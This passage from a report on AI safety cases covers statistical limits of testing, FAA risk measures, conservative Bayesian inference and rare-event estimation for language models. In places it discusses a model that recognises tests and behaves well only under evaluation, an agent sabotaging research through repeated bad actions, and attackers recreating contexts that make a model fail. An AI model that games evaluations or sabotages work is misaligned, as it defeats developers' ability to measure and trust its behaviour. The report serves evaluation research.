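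*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) tries to keep the stakes low by design. An AI agent does research in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then the developer resets the whole system. The paper argues that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, and that an agent with a low enough error rate cannot take that many in one run.

But an average over runs does not support that argument. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the average error rate is 0.1% and Z is 20. If every run has the average rate, the expected number of bad actions per run is one, and the chance of 20 is negligible. If one run in 100 has an error rate of 10% and the rest have none, the average is the same, but that one run contains about 100 bad actions. The sketch proposes using a probability distribution for the error rate, which would solve the problem if the distribution covered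 differences between runs, but a distribution for the average alone would be too narrow. The sketch also proposes retraining during the run. This might correct a bad run before it reached 20 errors, but the safety case would have to show that retraining worked fast enough.

The average failure rate changes when people select the contexts in which copies run. In case B, an attacker who recognised the bad context could recreate it in 10,000 more copies and cause about 100,000 failures, a hundred times the original total. An attacker would gain nothing by doing this in case A, where no context is worse than another. When someone deliberately searches for risky inputs, the riskiest ones therefore matter more than the average one. Ordinary users can have a similar effect if a risky prompt becomes popular.

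A low total risk can hide a high risk to a few people, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calculates two numbers. Its draft *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* defines "fleet risk" as the expected number of deaths from a defect over the remaining life of the affected aircraft, and "individual risk" as the chance of fatal injury per flight hour. If parts of the fleet have different individual risks, analysts must use the highest one rather than combine them. The FAA published the draft for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025).

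The handbook's guidelines for deciding whether a large aircraft has a safety problem are three expected deaths and an individual risk of one in ten million per flight hour. Suppose a defect affects five aircraft in a fleet of 500. Each has 3,000 flight hours left and carries 150 people, and the defect gives everyone on board a one-in-a-million chance of death per hour. The expected number of deaths is 2.25 and the individual risk averaged over all 500 aircraft is one in 100 million per hour, so both are under the guidelines. But people on the five affected aircraft face ten times the guideline risk, which is visible only when individual risk is calculated for those aircraft separately.

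The FAA has applied similar reasoning to aircraft design. Its traditional "average risk" requirement limits catastrophic failures to about one in a billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) adds "specific risk" limits for cases in which one hidden fault leaves an aircraft a single failure away from catastrophe. The probability that the hidden fault is present must be at most one in 1,000, and while it is present, the chance of catastrophe must be at most about one in 100,000 per flight hour. A fault present on one flight in 100,000 that raised the hourly risk to one in 10,000 would meet the average limit but exceed the specific one.

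Users of the file-tidying assistant who keep mirrored folders are in much the same position as passengers on a flight with a hidden fault. The FAA rule requires manufacturers to eliminate hidden faults where practical, unless the system would meet the average limits even if the fault had already occurred. A developer could borrow this exception. If a model met its required failure rate in the worst context that any group of users would encounter, the developer would not need a separate limit for each group.

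## What a test with no failures shows about millions of copies

A developer can only estimate a model's true failure rate. For dangerous behaviour, the evidence is often a set of tests in which the model never failed. A model that passes thousands of tests can still fail hundreds of thousands of times across a large fleet of copies.

### The rule of three

If tests are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

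(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n tests. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n. Raising the standard to 99% raises the bound to about 4.6/n, and a single failure in n tests raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

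After 10,000 tests with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A fleet that failed at that rate would fail 300,000 times in a billion queries. The real number might be zero, and the test results are consistent with both.

The developer would need three billion tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a billion. A 0.1% limit on the chance of catastrophe can require a failure rate of one in a trillion, and showing that would take three trillion tests without a failure. ChatGPT would take more than three years to receive that many messages at its mid-2025 rate.

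### A dangerous context that the tests never include

Suppose one in 100,000 requests to the file-tidying assistant involves mirrored folders, and the assistant again fails on half of those requests and no others. If a developer picks 10,000 test prompts at random from real use, the chance that none involves mirrored folders is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. Yet over a billion requests, the fleet would encounter mirrored folders about 10,000 times and fail about 5,000 times.

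The rule of three still holds in this example, since the average failure rate of 5 in a million is far below the bound of 3 in 10,000. But the bound covers only the average. A test that includes no dangerous contexts puts no limit on the failure rate within them, which could be 100%.

By the same arithmetic, the developer would need about 300,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous context, and about 600,000 for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. A developer who already suspects a particular context can test it separately with far fewer prompts, but that doesn't help with contexts nobody has thought of.

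Ordinary software has many faults that very rarely cause errors. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. One user would almost certainly never see such a fault. If a million copies ran around the clock, it would appear in one of them roughly every two days.

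### Ten samples from each of 1,000 prompts

Evaluators often run each prompt several times. Ten samples from each of 1,000 prompts make 10,000 runs, but using n = 10,000 in the rule of three is correct only if every prompt carries the same risk.

At the other extreme, each prompt either always fails or never does, so the nine samples after the first add no information. The developer has in effect run 1,000 tests, and the bound is 3 in 1,000.

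Most cases lie in between. Suppose that a share f of prompts is risky, that each risky prompt fails with probability q per sample, and that the rest never fail. A risky prompt passes all ten samples with probability (1 − q)^10, so the chance of a completely clean test is

[1 − f(1 − (1 − q)^10)]^1,000.

Setting this to 5% gives the largest share of risky prompts that the test allows, and multiplying that share by q gives the average failure rate.

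| Failure probability of a risky prompt | Highest average rate that the clean test allows |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 4.6 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 15 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 30 in 10,000 |

After a test with no failures, the developer can't estimate q and so doesn't know which row applies. The cautious choice is to count prompts rather than runs. With a budget of 10,000 runs, testing 10,000 different prompts once each would give a tighter bound on the average than testing 1,000 prompts ten times each.

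Different prompts can also be less independent than they look. If an evaluator wrote all 1,000 prompts from 20 templates and risk depended mainly on the template, the effective sample size would be closer to 20, and the bound would be about 14%.

### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers ran into this problem when they began to rely on software in aircraft and reactors. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about ten billion hours on average before it failed, so a tester with one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

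Fixing bugs as they appear does not save enough time. Butler and Finelli took a real program whose failure rate had fallen as programmers removed its first six bugs, and extrapolated the trend. The program would have reached the required reliability once 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. For an assessor who starts with no relevant knowledge, they found that the chance of surviving a further time t after a failure-free time t₀ is

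t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one. If we count queries instead of hours, a fleet that passes 10,000 tests without a failure has only about a one-in-100,000 chance of answering a billion queries without one. The exact figure depends on how we represent having no prior knowledge, which is open to dispute, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that this choice cannot account for a difference of several orders of magnitude.

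They also considered whether a developer's track record could supply the missing evidence. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, an assessor who started with no opinion should expect the next one to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company with ten safe models, that is 11/12, or about 92%, and the estimate applies only if the new model is similar enough to the old ones. This is useful evidence, but very weak support for a failure rate of one in a billion.

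AI developers have an advantage over aircraft engineers because they can run thousands of copies of a model side by side. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. They calculated that at a tenth of a second per test, a system that handles one input a day would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of a million years. Language models receive inputs too often to fit this exception, but running copies in parallel also shortens testing. ChatGPT's mid-2025 service could handle three billion short queries in about 29 hours, so a test of that size would be expensive but physically feasible. It would not be feasible for an agent that works for a day on each task.

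Somebody also has to check the results. Butler and Finelli note that judging whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. With AI, another model would have to do most of the judging. If that model misses half of all failures, the bound doubles. If it systematically misses one kind of failure, the test gives no bound on that kind.

### The driving example

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. At the time, crashes were killing 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

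That was the best case. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of continuous driving by the same 100 cars.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in the best case. Mileage alone does not meet the standard, because the calculation also requires zero deaths, and Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. At the 2013 national death rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance.

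The evidence is much stronger for more common events. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers. The company adjusts the human figure for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and excludes freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.

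The total also hides differences between cities. In Atlanta, Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries or deaths in 8.6 million miles, but the upper bound from the rule of three is still 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human benchmark of 0.22. In Los Angeles, it had none in 67.1 million miles, so the bound is 0.04, well below the benchmark of 0.15. Applying the national result to Atlanta requires arguing that Atlanta is like the other cities, which the Atlanta data alone cannot show.

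### Combining tests with other grounds for confidence

Before testing a system, engineers usually know how they designed it and what checks they made. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) lets them use that knowledge without claiming too much for it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked on an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), starting from an expert who is not certain that a claim about a system is true.

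Ordinary Bayesian methods require a full probability distribution for the failure rate before testing. Few experts could justify one, and when tests show no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on its shape. CBI asks for much less. In the version by Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, the main inputs are:

- an engineering goal, ε, which is a very low failure rate that the designers aimed for;
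- the assessor's confidence before testing, θ, that the system meets that goal;
- the failure rate that the safety case requires, b, which is higher than ε;
- the number of tests and the number of failures.

Many distributions fit these inputs. CBI finds the one that gives the least confidence that the true rate is at or below b. For a clean test, this worst case puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above b, where the system is unacceptable but hardest to catch. The output is the confidence that remains after n clean tests:

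θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n].

For 95% confidence, this works out to approximately

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (b − ε).

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the driving problem, with the goal that the cars be 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who was 90% confident before testing that the cars met this goal would need 69 million miles without a death to conclude that they were as safe as humans, instead of the 275 million given by the rule of three. An assessor who was only 10% confident would need 476 million. At 50%, the formula gives almost the same number as the rule of three.

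Suppose a developer needs to show that an AI model fails less than once in a million queries and is 90% confident, before testing, that it fails less than once in 100 million. CBI would require about 755,000 tests without a failure, compared with three million under the rule of three. This reduces the number of tests by only a factor of four, and the reduction depends entirely on whether the developer can justify that 90% confidence.

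Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe a larger gain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. If engineers are 95% confident that a system has no faults, they can use n hours of clean operation to predict about another 10n. They can then release the system in stages, using the clean record from each stage to support a larger one. Starting from 10,000 clean tests, an AI developer could release the model for 100,000 queries, then a million, and so on up to a billion. ChatGPT received 100,000 messages about every three and a half seconds in mid-2025, so the first stage would have to be tiny for a service of that size. Early users would also bear more risk per query than later ones.

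The hard part for AI is getting the starting confidence. Aircraft engineers get it by examining the design in detail, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning because the trained system's inner workings are opaque. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they write that random testing and red-teaming "deliver very low confidence", and they recommend surrounding the AI with simpler guards that engineers can verify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a self-driving car could come partly from a separate safety system that does not use machine learning. A high θ for an AI product may therefore have to come from what surrounds the model. This is difficult for a chatbot, because a simple guard cannot recognise every harmful answer.

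CBI also cannot justify a claim stronger than the engineering goal, however many clean tests there are, because its inputs contain no information about lower rates. Failures can greatly increase the amount of testing it requires. Zhao and colleagues found that to support a claim of a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, CBI would require 78.9 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion for the classical method.

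The standard version also assumes that tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes this by letting the assessor state how strongly they believe that one run affects the next. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) modelled a car's safety monitor and gave the assessor some doubt about independence. As clean results accumulated, confidence first rose, then fell, eventually approaching zero. A very long clean run could mean that the tests were independent and the failure rate was very low, or that the system had stayed in easy conditions throughout. With enough clean results, the worst-case calculation favours the second explanation.

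Salako and Muhammad also found that assessors can be too optimistic if they don't record the type of failure. Their monitor could fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger. An assessor who recorded both simply as "failure" might conclude that a modest amount of failure-free operation would restore confidence after one mistake. If the assessor recorded the type, the amount required could be 1,000 times larger, or no amount could be enough. An AI evaluator who counts unnecessary refusals and harmful answers together as "errors" could be too optimistic in the same way.

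### When tests do not resemble deployment

All of these calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of the situations the fleet will encounter. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that meeting this assumption is difficult even for conventional software, because the tester needs an accurate picture of real use and must sample from it accurately. Using the system "randomly" is not enough. It can be done for some products, and Littlewood and Strigini cite industrial cases in which later use confirmed the predictions from tests. But they also note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

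Unlike aircraft software, a language model may pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously convenient opportunity to misbehave, and behave better than it would in real use. Suppose it recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Of 10,000 clean tests, only 1,000 would then be evidence about deployment, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the model recognised every test, there would be no bound, however many more tests of the same kind were run.

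Zhao and colleagues analysed a similar problem for cars tested in one city and released in another. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the cars meet the engineering goal in the first city, and the cars have driven 69 million miles there without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the second city is no more dangerous, the cars need to drive another 19 million miles there without a death. If the assessor is 80% confident, they need to drive 170 million.

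The first city can stand for a test environment and the second for deployment. If a developer has the same 90% confidence in the goal and 80% confidence that deployment is no more dangerous than the tests, clean tests alone could never raise its confidence in the deployed model above about 78%. To reach 95%, the developer would have to be at least 95.5% confident that deployment was no more dangerous. Past a certain point, further clean tests lower confidence in the model, because a nearly perfect record makes it more likely that the first city was unusually safe. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. A language model that behaved well only in tests would also produce a nearly perfect record.

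The most direct remedy is to collect the evidence from real use. Waymo's cars were carrying passengers on real streets, so their results for serious crashes are more convincing than any from a test track could be. But the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. That was tolerable for Waymo partly because a crash harms a few people at a time, but it would not be tolerable for a failure that could kill thousands.

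An AI developer can reduce this risk by replaying logged conversations, with personal details removed, and having a new model write the next reply. The prompts then appear about as often as they do in real use, and they contain fewer signs of a test. But the logs contain what users asked an older model, and people may give a more capable model different tasks. The user's next message also responds to the old model's answer, so a replay becomes less realistic with each turn. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem for a car that brakes, where evaluators have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking to find out whether it was necessary. An agent that sends emails or deletes files needs a simulated environment, which may bring back the signs of a test.

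Even a perfect replay doesn't make the sample larger. To measure before release a risk as rare as the mirrored folders, a developer still needs either far more conversations or a method that works with fewer.

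## Estimating the probability of a behaviour too rare to observe

A developer who simply runs the model needs tens of millions of outputs to measure a behaviour that appears once in a million. Statisticians in finance and engineering have long had methods that need far fewer outputs, and since 2024 researchers have been adapting them to language models. Most of these methods make failures artificially common and then calculate how rare they are in ordinary use.

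### The failure rate of one prompt and of many

"Failure rate" can refer to two quantities. One is the elicitation probability of a fixed prompt, p(x), where only the model's random choices vary. The other is the average of p(x) over a distribution of prompts, such as the requests a fleet receives in a month.

Ten runs of the file-tidying assistant on a request that involves mirrored folders would almost certainly expose its mistake, but such requests are so rare that they are hard to find. If the assistant instead failed once in a million runs on every request, testers could use any prompt but would struggle to find a failing output. A method that solves one of these problems may not help with the other.

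### Importance sampling

For a fixed prompt, let P(o) be the probability that the deployed model produces output o, and let B(o) again be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is the sum over all possible outputs:

p = Σ P(o) × B(o).

Now take a substitute model that fails more often, and let Q(o) be the probability that it produces o. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(o) leaves the sum unchanged:

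p = Σ Q(o) × [P(o)/Q(o)] × B(o).

The right-hand side is an average over outputs drawn from the substitute. An evaluator can estimate it by sampling N outputs from the substitute, scoring each harmless output 0 and each failure P(o)/Q(o), and taking the mean score. This is importance sampling, and the ratio P(o)/Q(o) is the output's weight. The estimate is correct on average as long as the substitute can produce every failure that the deployed model can. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an evaluator with access to both models' token probabilities can calculate the weights.

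Sampling from the substitute can take far fewer outputs than sampling from the deployed model. Suppose the deployed model's failure probability, p, is one in a million. With plain sampling, the relative standard error after N outputs is √((1 − p)/(Np)), so reducing it to 10% takes about 100 million outputs. Now suppose the substitute fails 10% of the time, and each failure is 100,000 times as likely to come from it as from the deployed model. Every failure then has a weight of 1/100,000. A sample of 900 outputs would contain about 90 failures, for an estimate of 90/100,000 divided by 900, or one in a million. Because the weights are all equal, only the number of failures is uncertain, and the same formula with 0.1 in place of p gives a relative error of 10% for 900 outputs.

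In practice the weights vary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error into two parts, which in simplified notation are

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + V/r],

where r is the substitute's failure rate and V is the variance of the weights on failures, scaled so that their mean is 1. If the standard deviation of the weights equals their mean, V is 1 and the evaluator needs 1,900 outputs instead of 900. If it is ten times the mean, the evaluator needs about 101,000. Long outputs make this worse because small differences multiply. If the deployed model were just 1% likelier than the substitute to choose each of 1,000 tokens, the weight of that output would be about 21,000.

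### When the substitute misses a kind of failure

Suppose that, on some request, the file assistant can delete a wanted file either by mistaking it for a duplicate or by running a clean-up command in the wrong folder. Each mistake happens once in two million runs, so p is one in a million. The substitute makes the duplicate mistake in 10% of runs but the wrong-folder mistake only once in ten million.

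In 900 outputs, the evaluator will see about 90 duplicate mistakes, each with a weight of 1/200,000, and will estimate p at one in two million, half the true value. The chance of seeing a wrong-folder mistake is about one in 11,000. If one appeared, its weight of 5 would make the estimate more than 5,000 times too high. These rare overestimates exactly balance the usual underestimates, so the method can be correct on average and still give too low an answer nearly every time. If wrong-folder mistakes made up 99% of the deployed model's failures, the usual estimate would be too low by a factor of 100 instead of two.

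The evaluator would see no sign of a problem in the sample. All 90 weights are identical, the calculated error is about 10%, and a second batch would probably give a similar result. The true value of V in this example is about 250,000, but the sample estimate is zero. Yang and colleagues call the problem under-coverage and stress that evaluators cannot use the weights on observed failures to verify that the substitute covers the unobserved ones.

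Taking a larger sample from the same substitute is a poor remedy, because the evaluator would need about 30 million outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong-folder mistake. That is five times as many as they would need from the deployed model.

### Rare inputs to very small models

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the structure of the network, without finding an input that causes one. Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. Multiplying the probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to estimate by sampling in practice. But the multiplication assumes that the features are independent. If the same unusual inputs activated all 20, the true probability could be as high as one in 100.

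Part of the motivation was to detect deceptive models. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test will occasionally fail to recognise one, so it should be at least slightly more likely than a harmless model to behave catastrophically in tests. Even a quite inaccurate estimate of that probability could distinguish the two. However, the programme depends on an automatic detector of catastrophes, which the researchers did not know how to build, and their methods had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

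Wu and Hilton (2024), also at the Alignment Research Center, ran the first systematic comparison of estimation methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They made the model's output deterministic and randomised the input instead. Their prompts were random strings of tokens from eight formally defined distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order, and the "behaviour" was a tiny model with one, two or four layers choosing a particular next token. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to work.

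Two methods used importance sampling, shifting the input distribution towards strings that favoured the target token. Two others recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from it. One of these split each recorded activity pattern into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling generally did best. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, so it tends to fail where red-teaming fails. The comparison is also rough for the rarest tokens, because the reference values came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion token would appear only about four times.

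Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested the same small models and found that importance sampling often gave estimates of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by using the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates, but a developer would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu designed a scoring rule that can handle zeros and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. When the rule penalised errors in both directions about equally, their own method did best on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When it penalised underestimates much more, the recombination method could do best because it tended to overestimate.

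Anyone writing a safety case has reason to prefer overestimates. But a method that tends to overestimate the probability of tokens in a four-layer model will not necessarily overestimate the probability of a dangerous behaviour in a large one.

### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

Serious work on whole outputs began in 2026. In February, *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapted a technique from physics to a model with eight million parameters that writes children's stories. The software cuts a finished story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result according to a score. The researchers varied how strongly the software favoured high or low scores, then combined the results to estimate how often the model would write a story that was very hard to read, or one to which it assigned an extremely low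 probability.

They chose these measures to demonstrate the method, and neither is a safety failure. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the rare event. When Yang and colleagues tried it on the appearance of particular words, it was accurate for moderately rare words but found no examples of words with probabilities below about one in 100,000. Because the method changes one story a little at a time, it is slow to reach a failure unlike any of the stories near it.

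Angell, Singhal and colleagues applied importance sampling to AI safety in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026). They first gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without attempting a jailbreak. With randomness switched off, so that each model had only one possible answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random answers sampled per request, Llama answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 63.9%.

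Angell and colleagues built a substitute by altering the model's internal activity so that it refused less often, then blending the altered model with the original to keep the weights from growing too large. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer outputs. For example, they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 outputs.

That saving is useful, but it does not show that the method works for much rarer failures. A behaviour with a probability of one in 10,000 appears about once in 10,000 samples, so the reference values provide almost no information about lower probabilities. The main comparison also left out requests for which the plain samples contained no failure. The method requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason at length. For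 conversations, they propose, but have not tried, adding a simulated user. Its turns would cancel out of the importance weights because the same simulated user would reply to both models.

In the 2026 forum report *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate the rate of a rare behaviour without using weights. They mixed the small open model Qwen 3 4B with a less safe version of itself in varying proportions and measured how often each mixture complied with a harmful request, starting where compliance was common. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model rose. If three evenly spaced mixtures complied 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, extending the line would give 0.01% for the next mixture, and so on down to the unmixed original.

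The 30-fold saving in the title is for ranking prompts by risk. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, and asked which of them it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen risky request above a randomly chosen safe one. Their method matched plain sampling on this score with up to 30 times fewer outputs. But because the score depends only on the ranking, it would be the same if every estimated probability were 100 times too low. They also report beating importance sampling, although they used the less safe version as the substitute without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. They acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

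The best-verified results for very low probabilities come from Yang and colleagues, who published in September. They train the substitute to produce the rare event more often and penalise it for differing from the original more than necessary. During training, software increases the penalty if the weights become too uneven and reduces it otherwise.

Most of their rare events were the appearance of a particular word or word fragment in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. They chose these events because they could check their estimates. A model assigns every token a probability at every step, so adding up those probabilities over ordinary outputs gives an accurate reference value even for a token that never appears in them. Plain sampling would take about 100 billion outputs to measure a one-in-a-billion event to within 10%.

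On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, 128 outputs from the trained substitute were enough to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the truth for events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million. For events between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even including the computation used to train the substitute. For common events, that training wasted computation. Plain sampling was roughly 59 times as efficient for estimating the chance that three common words would appear in order, which was about one in 390.

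The gains also shrank when the event could happen in more ways. The method cut the number of outputs by a factor of up to 2,090 for three words in a fixed order, but by at most 196 for three words in any order, because the substitute had to cover every ordering. An agent can behave dangerously in far more ways than that. Training also needs a signal that points towards the event, such as the probability of a delete command, and Yang and colleagues warn that the penalty cannot recover kinds of failure that the signal does not cover.

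### How much the choice of prompts matters

Methods that estimate the probability for a fixed prompt don't determine which prompts to test, and small changes in wording can affect the result more than any other factor. Angell and colleagues had another AI reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest rewording.

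The first of these figures is far too small for them to check, and under-coverage may have made it a large underestimate. Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates also exaggerates the difference. But plain sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner. An evaluator who measured only the original wording, however precisely, would have learned little about other wordings of the same request.

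In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a behaviour occurs over many prompts without access to the model's weights or token probabilities. Their method, RareTrap, turns random numbers into strings of about 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. The resulting distribution of prompts is precisely defined but doesn't resemble what people type. They looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that were almost entirely repetition, both of which waste computing power.

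RareTrap estimates in stages how often a model's answers reach 20,000 tokens. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, about a tenth of the initial prompts led to answers that reached 878 tokens. The software generated variations on those prompts and kept the ones whose answers still reached 878. A tenth of this new set reached 1,719 tokens, and at the next stage a tenth reached 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% reached 20,000. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 gives an estimate of 0.034%, from 3,700 calls to the model. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%.

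Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, and in some cases it changed the estimate by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues tested two recent open models with prompts from two surrogates:

| Model and behaviour | Prompts from Qwen3-0.6B | Prompts from Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, very long answer | 0.13% | 0.67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, very long answer | 7.2% | 8.6% |
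| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, repetitive answer | 5.7% | 0.61% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, repetitive answer | 5.0% | 0.088% |

Comparisons between models also changed with the set of prompts used. Qwen was about 55 times as likely as Nemotron to give a very long answer with one set, but 13 times as likely with the other. On repetition, the two models were almost equal with one set, but Nemotron was seven times worse with the other.

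Eshra and colleagues describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. RareTrap's results agreed with plain sampling in the four cases where they compared the two, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much lower probabilities. The method also needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as the length of an answer. It is harder to measure how close an agent is to betraying its user.

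### Sampling only from the deployed model

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that samples every continuation from the deployed model instead of using a substitute. It pauses many unfinished answers, groups them by how likely they seem to end in failure, and shifts effort towards the riskier groups. Suppose that 4 out of 100 unfinished answers look risky. The software might replace those 4 with 50 copies that together represent 4% of the probability, and the other 96 with 50 that represent 96%. The estimate is correct on average however the software forms the groups.

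However, the efficiency gain is much smaller. On a task where a small model had about a one-in-80,000 chance of writing a toxic story, the best version was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping the partly written answers by their toxicity, or at random, was less efficient than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on larger models, and in three cases they report for Llama-3.1-8B, their estimates were closer to the reference values than those from Angell and colleagues' method. But those failures had probabilities of 0.25% to 3.8%, common enough to measure by plain sampling.

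Another of their experiments shows under-coverage. They prepared each method for one definition of a toxic story, then lowered the threshold to include milder stories and reused the existing outputs. The true rate rose to about 2.9 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues' method gave 1.2 in 10,000, 58% too low, because its substitute had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The same outputs had given an estimate within about 3% of the reference value for the original definition. Liu and colleagues' own estimates for the wider definition were within 15%.

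A developer who discovers a new kind of harm after testing therefore cannot simply search the old outputs for it. If those outputs came from a substitute for the deployed model, the developer may have to build a new substitute and sample again.

### What the estimates can support in a safety case

The estimates are most useful for deciding which contexts to sample most. A developer with 10,000 test contexts could rank them with a method that needs little compute, then do most of its plain sampling on the 100 that seem riskiest. If the ranking is imperfect, the developer wastes some effort, but the failure rates it reports for those 100 contexts still come from sampling the deployed model.

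Estimates can also support a claim that a new version of a model is safer than the last, if the prompts, the judge and the method stay the same. The claim covers only those prompts, as the RareTrap results show. Retraining can also make the comparison misleading. If it removed the file assistant's duplicate mistakes but left its wrong-folder mistakes, an estimate made with a substitute that hardly ever made wrong-folder mistakes would make it look as if nearly all the risk had gone, when half of it remained.

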